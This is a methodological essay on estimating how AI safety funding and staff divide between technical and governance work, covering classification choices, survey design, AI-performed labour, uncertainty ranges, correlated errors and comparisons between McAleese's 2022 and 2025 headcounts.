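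That work uses technical methods, but its stated users include policymakers who write reporting rules. Two of its authors were seasonal fellows at GovAI. If each stayed for three months, they would add two people to a headcount but only half an FTE over a year.

McAleese counts METR's staff as entirely technical, but METR describes its purpose as informing the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. Its home page features both measurements of how long a task AI models can complete and a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI. The same staff may have worked on both, but a list of publications can't show how they divided their time.

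The Cambridge employee gives more direct evidence, commenting that much of the Leverhulme Centre's relevant work is technical evaluation and benchmarking, which its researchers then use to advise on policy. McAleese's table counts the whole centre as non-technical. Classifying people by method would move many of these researchers to the technical side, though classifying them by purpose could leave them where they are.

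Company records would be of limited help. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track their number of AI researchers by team, which their personnel departments already know. They also rate this data as moderately to highly sensitive, so companies may not share it publicly. The proposed count excludes legal, business and operational staff, and people who build products on top of existing models. This suits a study of AI research, but using the count to estimate the technical share would leave out many of the people who do governance work. In the ten-person example, counting only researchers and engineers would give a technical share of 100%.

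### What to ask in a time-use survey

A survey of working time could remove much of the uncertainty about how many people do both kinds of work. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what researchers have on their screens, with categories such as writing code, designing experiments, meetings and reviewing AI output. This would be more accurate than memory, but it would record what researchers are doing rather than why, and code for an alignment experiment can look the same as code for a government test. Chan and colleagues also note that the software would miss thinking away from the computer and that employees might object to being watched.

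Asking people directly would be cheaper. The survey would need to establish:

- how many hours they worked in a particular week, and how many of those were on AI safety;
- how many safety hours went to making AI systems safer, to laws, policies and institutions, or to work meant for both;
- who was expected to use the results of the mixed work;
- how much time went to management, training or administration, and which teams it supported;
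- whether another organisation would also report those hours.

The third question is essential for evaluators, because "I ran model tests" doesn't show whether the work was technical or governance. An evaluator could answer that 60% of the testing was for researchers and 40% for a regulator. If the same test served both, the survey should record those hours separately so that the split can be calculated with and without them.

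Surveys should ask people how they spent one recent week, with the weeks spread across the year. Policy staff may work mostly on a bill while a legislature is debating it, and researchers may work only on evaluations before a model's release. A survey in a single month could reach either group at an unusual time.

The sample wouldn't have to be very large. If people's technical shares typically differed from the average by 35 percentage points, a random sample of 200 would measure that average to within about 2.5 points (one standard error). Uneven response rates are a bigger concern. Researchers at small nonprofits might answer readily while company staff needed permission, so the surveyors would have to weight the results by type of employer. This weighting again requires a reasonable list of the field, including the people McAleese's readers said were missing.

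### AI labour

Even a perfect survey of people would now miss a growing part of the work, because AI systems do some of it. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, Claude led an estimated 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, and AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the company's research work. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part of the work Anthropic measured.

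To see how much this could matter, suppose that Claude's 26% also applies to technical safety work, and that "leads" means doing the work in place of a person. People would then account for only 74% of the work, and McAleese's 604 technical FTEs would correspond to 816 FTEs of work in total:

604 / 0.74 = 816

If governance stayed at 500, the technical share would rise from 55% to 62%. If the adjustment applied only to the 90 technical FTEs that McAleese lists at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the share would rise to 56%. If AI led the same fraction of governance work, the share would stay at 55%.

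These assumptions favor the larger adjustment. Anthropic's 26% covers all its AI research, most of which isn't about safety, and a person still directs or checks the work that Claude leads. McAleese's count also dates from 2025, when AI did less. However, safety research may be using more AI than other research. KSL reports that safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in the July sample week, but 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out. EconoTimes instead described the 12% as AI-driven work's share of all research compute. If KSL's version is right, safety's share was twice as high in AI-run research as in research overall.

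Counting AI agents as staff would be a mistake. Anthropic had about 30,000 of them doing research and engineering at any one time in August. If 6% worked on safety, that would be 1,800 agents, three times the number of people in McAleese's technical total. An agent may spend an hour on a minor bug or do in a day what would take a researcher a week, so the number of agents is a poor measure of how much research they complete.

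A better approach is to ask staff how much longer their work would have taken without AI. Chan and colleagues propose similar survey questions about speed and hours saved, and suggest comparing safety teams with other teams. If technical staff reported saving 15 hours in a 40-hour week and governance staff reported saving five, adding those hours to the corrected count would give a technical share of 60%. Chan and colleagues warn that such reports are subjective, and that people may stop mentioning a task once AI does all of it.

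Staff numbers alone may not show how much work AI has taken over, because people may become more valuable as AI does more of the routine work. Companies might keep hiring safety researchers to choose problems and check results, even while AI takes over most of the experiments. For this reason, Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking compute as a share of all research spending. A rising share could mean that machines are replacing labour, or that chips have become more expensive.

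AI may also take over some decisions about research direction. The Next Web describes an Anthropic experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. If that trend continues, a survey that records only who directed a project will become less useful.

Outsiders can't yet check how much human work Anthropic's AI replaces. The company gave evaluators unusual access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even for the researchers who could see it, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Until companies publish figures for safety work specifically, an estimator should report human FTEs separately from any estimate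 of AI labour, and state the assumptions behind that estimate.

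## Combining the corrections and comparing years

A real estimate contains several of these errors at once. To publish a single range, an estimator has to define what the estimate covers, calculate the widest range the records allow, and then narrow it with assumptions that readers can check.

### Fixing the scope

This example covers the dollar value of charitable awards made in 2025 by the funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Their figures total about $566 million. Company and government spending is left for a separate estimate.

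Even a count of charitable funding depends on which grants it includes. The bulletin mentions eight grants by the Future of Life Institute in 2025, worth $7.08 million, but leaves them out of its table. Foundations outside the AI safety field also fund work on AI. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes $3 million for a project on how communities can have a voice in directing AI. That project counts as governance work if the category covers any public decision about AI, but probably not if the work has to address serious harm. If the $566 million were 60% technical, adding $18 million of governance money would lower the technical share by about two percentage points.

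The choice between counting awards and counting payments needs the same care. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round, including $9.7 million in matching pledges, which count as awards now but as payments only once matched.

### The widest range

The next step is to add up only the sums whose category is known.

| Money awarded in 2025 | Technical | Governance |
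|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's technical safety total | $157.0M | |
| Schmidt Sciences' programme for safety research | $10.0M | |
| Coefficient Giving's grants to GovAI | | $3.0M |
| SFF's clearest cases | $2.8M | $6.4M |
| Sum | $169.8M | $9.4M |

Coefficient Giving supplied the first figure, using its own definition of technical safety. The GovAI figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*. SFF's clearest cases are eleven grants for technical research, such as $276,000 for Timaeus, and ten for policy groups, the largest being $1,635,000 for the AI Policy Institute. METR and FAR.AI also received SFF money, but they stay unclassified because METR does evaluations and FAR.AI has several kinds of programme.

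That leaves about $387 million, or 68% of the total, without a category. The technical share would be 30% if all of that money went to governance and 98% if all of it went to technical work. Money that went to neither is left out of the calculation, so it can't push the share outside those limits.

Dropping all the unclassified money would give a technical share of 95%. This is plainly wrong because the largest funder publishes a technical total but no matching governance total.

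The midpoint of the range is 64%, but it contains almost no information about the $387 million. Suppose Coefficient Giving confirmed that $58 million of its 2025 grants were for governance. The upper bound would fall to 89% and the midpoint to 59%, even though the grants themselves had not changed. The midpoint could be wrong by as much as 34 points, compared with at most four for the AI midpoint in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

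### Narrowing the range

An estimator usually knows something about the unclassified money. For example, Macroscopic's only named AI programme is AI governance, so most of its $30 million is unlikely to be technical. The table gives each block of money a low, central and high technical share. These shares are judgments that another estimator could replace. The last column shows the effect of changing one block's share at a time while keeping the others at their central values.

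| Unclassified money | Amount | Assumed technical share (low, central, high) | Resulting share for all money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: security and field-building | $194M | 40%, 60%, 80% | 56% to 70% |
| Coefficient Giving: everything else | $55M | 0%, 10%, 20% | 62% to 64% |
| Longview | $60M | 25%, 50%, 75% | 60% to 65% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 10%, 30%, 50% | 62% to 64% |
| Rest of SFF and three small funds | $48M | 25%, 50%, 75% | 61% to 65% |

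The technical share is 63% with every block at its central value, 49% with every block at its low value, and 76% with every block at its high value. The central result nearly equals the earlier midpoint only because both assume that about half of the unclassified money is technical, so it isn't independent support for that midpoint.

Security and field-building matter most in this table. Reading those grants would reduce the uncertainty far more than reading every grant from Macroscopic and the small funds. Leaving out the $194 million gives a slightly narrower range, 54% to 74%, but that range describes only the remaining grants.

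Errors in the records can be tested the same way:

- Adding $63 million of hidden gifts, 40% to 80% of them technical, gives a central share between 60% and 64%.
- If $50 million of Coefficient Giving's technical, security and field-building money is missing from its public lists, the central share falls to 58%.
- The documented double counting moves the share by 0.2 points at most.

All of these corrections are much smaller than the effect of reclassifying evaluations. If evaluations made up 68% of Coefficient Giving's technical grants in 2025, as in Barnes's partial count for 2024, then counting them as governance would lower the central estimate of the technical share from 63% to 44%. The range would shift from 49–76% to 30–57%.

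An estimator should publish a separate range for each definition instead of merging the two into "30% to 76%", because readers may already know which definition they want.

### Errors with a common cause

The range of 49% to 76% assumes that all five judgments are wrong in the same direction. If they were independent, some would be too high and others too low. Statisticians combine two independent errors, *a* and *b*, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If the errors are related, the formula has another term:

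combined error = √(a² + b² + 2rab)

Here *r* is the correlation between the errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always moving together). The first block of money can move the share by 6.9 points either way, and Longview's by 2.7. Together they could move it by 7.4 points if *r* is 0 and 9.6 if *r* is 1. Treating all five blocks as independent would shrink the range to 55–70%.

That would be too confident, because a coder who counts security work as technical will do so for every funder. Several funders also support the same organisations, so a wrong guess about how FAR.AI divides its budget affects more than one block.

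The choice makes a large difference in McAleese's first headcount, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), which estimates 277 technical researchers, with a range of 99 to 558. McAleese got the range by adding up the lower bounds for 22 rows, then the upper bounds, which assumes that every row is wrong in the same direction. Treating the rows as independent would narrow the range to about 203 to 374.

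The right answer is probably somewhere between the two. McAleese used the same few methods for many rows, such as counting the people who wrote safety publications, which is a poor way to estimate staff numbers at any organisation that publishes little. But some rows came from complete staff pages, and the errors in those rows are largely unrelated.

Averaging several estimates has the same weakness. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* combines three estimates, one of them based on McAleese's. McAleese's estimate alone had a 90% range of 110 to 552 technical FTEs. Averaging three independent estimates with ranges like that would narrow the range to roughly 155 to 393. But if all three overlook the same laboratories, the average will too, and the narrower range will make the omission harder to notice.

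A share can also be more reliable than the totals behind it when the same causes make both totals too high or too low. McAleese's 2022 estimate of non-technical researchers was 86, with a range of 41 to 203. The technical share is 71% if both the technical and non-technical totals are at their lower bounds, and 73% if both are at their upper bounds. It is 33% if the technical total is at its lower bound and the non-technical total is at its upper bound, and 93% in the reverse case.

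### When a steady error leaves the trend intact

Suppose a source always records 90% of technical money and 70% of governance money. If the true technical share falls from 60% to 50%, the source will show a fall from 66% to 56%. Both figures are about six points too high, but the source still shows the correct fall of about ten points.

If a source's coverage changes between years, the recorded technical share can change even when the true share does not. Suppose technical work receives 60% of funding in both years and the source records 90% of that money each time, but its coverage of governance funding improves from 50% to 90%. The recorded technical share falls from 73% to 60%, and readers would infer a shift towards governance that didn't happen.

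*A genealogy of AI safety* warns that part of the apparent growth in its data is "collection density", because it covers events from 2024 and 2025 in far more detail than those from 2005 to 2015. It also reports that governance funding grew about 46-fold, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. The yearly figures it quotes omit 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. If the full grant is counted in the year it was awarded, governance funding in 2019 was about three times that of 2023.

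### Did the field turn towards governance?

McAleese's two headcounts seem to show a large shift toward non-technical work. The 2022 post lists 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, which McAleese rounds up to about 300 and 100. The first version of the 2025 count lists 620 technical and 489 non-technical FTEs. In these counts, the technical share fell from 76% to 56%, while the non-technical count grew more than fivefold.

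The non-technical increase of 403 has several parts:

| Source of the change | FTEs |
|---|---|
| The 12 organisations named in 2022, which went from 76 to 166 | +90 |
| 13 organisations founded by 2022 but missing from that year's non-technical table | +128 |
| Organisations founded after 2022 | +195 |
| A row in 2022 for people at no listed organisation | −10 |

In the 2025 table, 294 of the 489 FTEs are at organisations that already existed in 2022. The 128 FTEs at organisations missing from the earlier table seem to reflect wider coverage, although some of those organisations may have hired people or started working on AI safety since then.

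Some of the growth at the 12 named organisations is also doubtful. The figure for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence rose from 4 to 25. In 2022, McAleese cut the figure after a commenter argued that only a few of the centre's researchers focused on safety. The employee's estimate would put the 2025 figure at about six, so most of the increase seems to come from a looser definition.

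The coverage of technical work had problems too, so correcting only the governance side would be unfair. The next table compares both sides in three ways. The last two rows use McAleese's corrected figure for Apart Research.

| Comparison | Technical share, 2022 | Technical share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as first published | 76% | 56% |
| Only organisations named in 2022, with closed ones counted as zero | 72% | 56% |
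| The 2025 list in both years, with every organisation at its later size | 57% | 55% |

The second row removes the effect of new names on the list, and most of the fall remains. This row still depends on McAleese's guesses at each date. The guess for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, for instance, drops from 25 to 10. If we instead used the figure of 18 from the Center's own researcher, and six for the Leverhulme Centre, the 2025 share would be 60%. The row also leaves out METR, which grew out of the Alignment Research Center, an organisation on the 2022 list.

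The third row uses the same list for both years, and the fall almost disappears. However, this assumes that no organisation hired anyone between the two years. If GovAI grew from 10 people to 40, counting 40 in both years hides a real move towards governance.

None of these comparisons shows technical work's share rising, so the share probably did fall. The fall could be anywhere from two to twenty percentage points.

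Archived staff pages would be the best evidence for separating hiring from changes in coverage. Someone could look up the 2022 staff page of each organisation on the 2025 list and apply one definition to both years. GovAI and the 13 organisations missing in 2022 would be the best places to start, since they account for 158 FTEs of the apparent growth. Founding years alone aren't enough, because an older institute may have started its AI safety work only recently.

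For the 2022 model, McAleese assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line from zero, and estimated technical growth at 28% a year. The 2025 model used fixed staff sizes and gave 21%. Part of the difference comes from the models, so it isn't good evidence that growth slowed.

### Breaks in the funding record

The Long-Term Future Fund shows how a funder can seem to shrink when its reporting changes. It gave about $5–6 million a year through 2024, but its public database shows only $1.2 million for 2025 and $0.69 million for 2026. Its last narrative payout report covers a period ending in March 2024. The fund's own payout chart shows $1.52 million for 2026, more than twice the database figure. Giving probably fell, but the database can't show by how much.

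Its replacement has a different scope. EA Funds says the Transformative AI Fund will support biosecurity and nuclear projects only where they overlap with AI. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated that about two-thirds of the older fund's 2023 grants were related to AI safety. Combining the two funds' totals into one series would therefore overstate AI safety funding in the earlier years. The new fund has promised quarterly reports with totals by cause area, which should make its own spending easier to track.

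New funders have a much larger effect. The bulletin projects that giving will rise from $566 million in 2025 to $1,852 million in 2026. About $416 million of the 2026 figure comes from five funders that are listed with a zero or a blank for 2025, including $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Without those five, giving would grow 2.5-fold instead of 3.3-fold.

Suppose technical work still receives 60% of the established funders' money but only 30% of the five newcomers'. The combined technical share falls to 53%, even though no established funder has changed its priorities. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, so its contribution to the fall would reflect a real change in the field. Astralis was already making grants before 2026, so part of its contribution would reflect grants missing from the 2025 record.

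Equal figures can also cover different categories of spending. The funding overview puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending in 2023 at about $46 million, and the funder reports $46 million for technical safety in 2024. Comparing these figures suggests that its spending did not change. Comparing the 2023 figure with the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 suggests that its spending nearly quadrupled. Neither comparison uses the same category in both years.

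Switching to a better database between years can create a new false trend. *Announcing Trace* describes a database that covers $2.8 billion from more than 700 funders since 2003, with rough estimates where exact numbers are missing. An estimator who switches to Trace should also use it to recalculate the earlier years, and should publish one year calculated from both the old and new sources to show how much the switch changes the estimate.

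### What a published split should state

- **Scope:** whose money or staff it covers, for which period, and whether it measures awards, payments, headcount or FTEs. The funding overview does this well, naming smaller funds, academic grants, individual donors and company laboratories as missing from its main chart. A comparison between years should also list any sources added or lost.
- **Category rules:** where evaluations, technical governance, security and field-building go, and what the share would be under the opposite choice.
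- **Transfers:** whether it counts regranted money at the source or at the recipient. The overview subtracts Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, so that money appears only once.
- **Unclassified share:** how much money or staff time has no known category, as an amount and as a percentage.
- **Range:** the widest bounds first, then a narrower range with the assumptions behind it. McAleese gave bounds for every organisation in 2022 but none in the 2025 tables, so the newer count looks more exact than the older one without being so.
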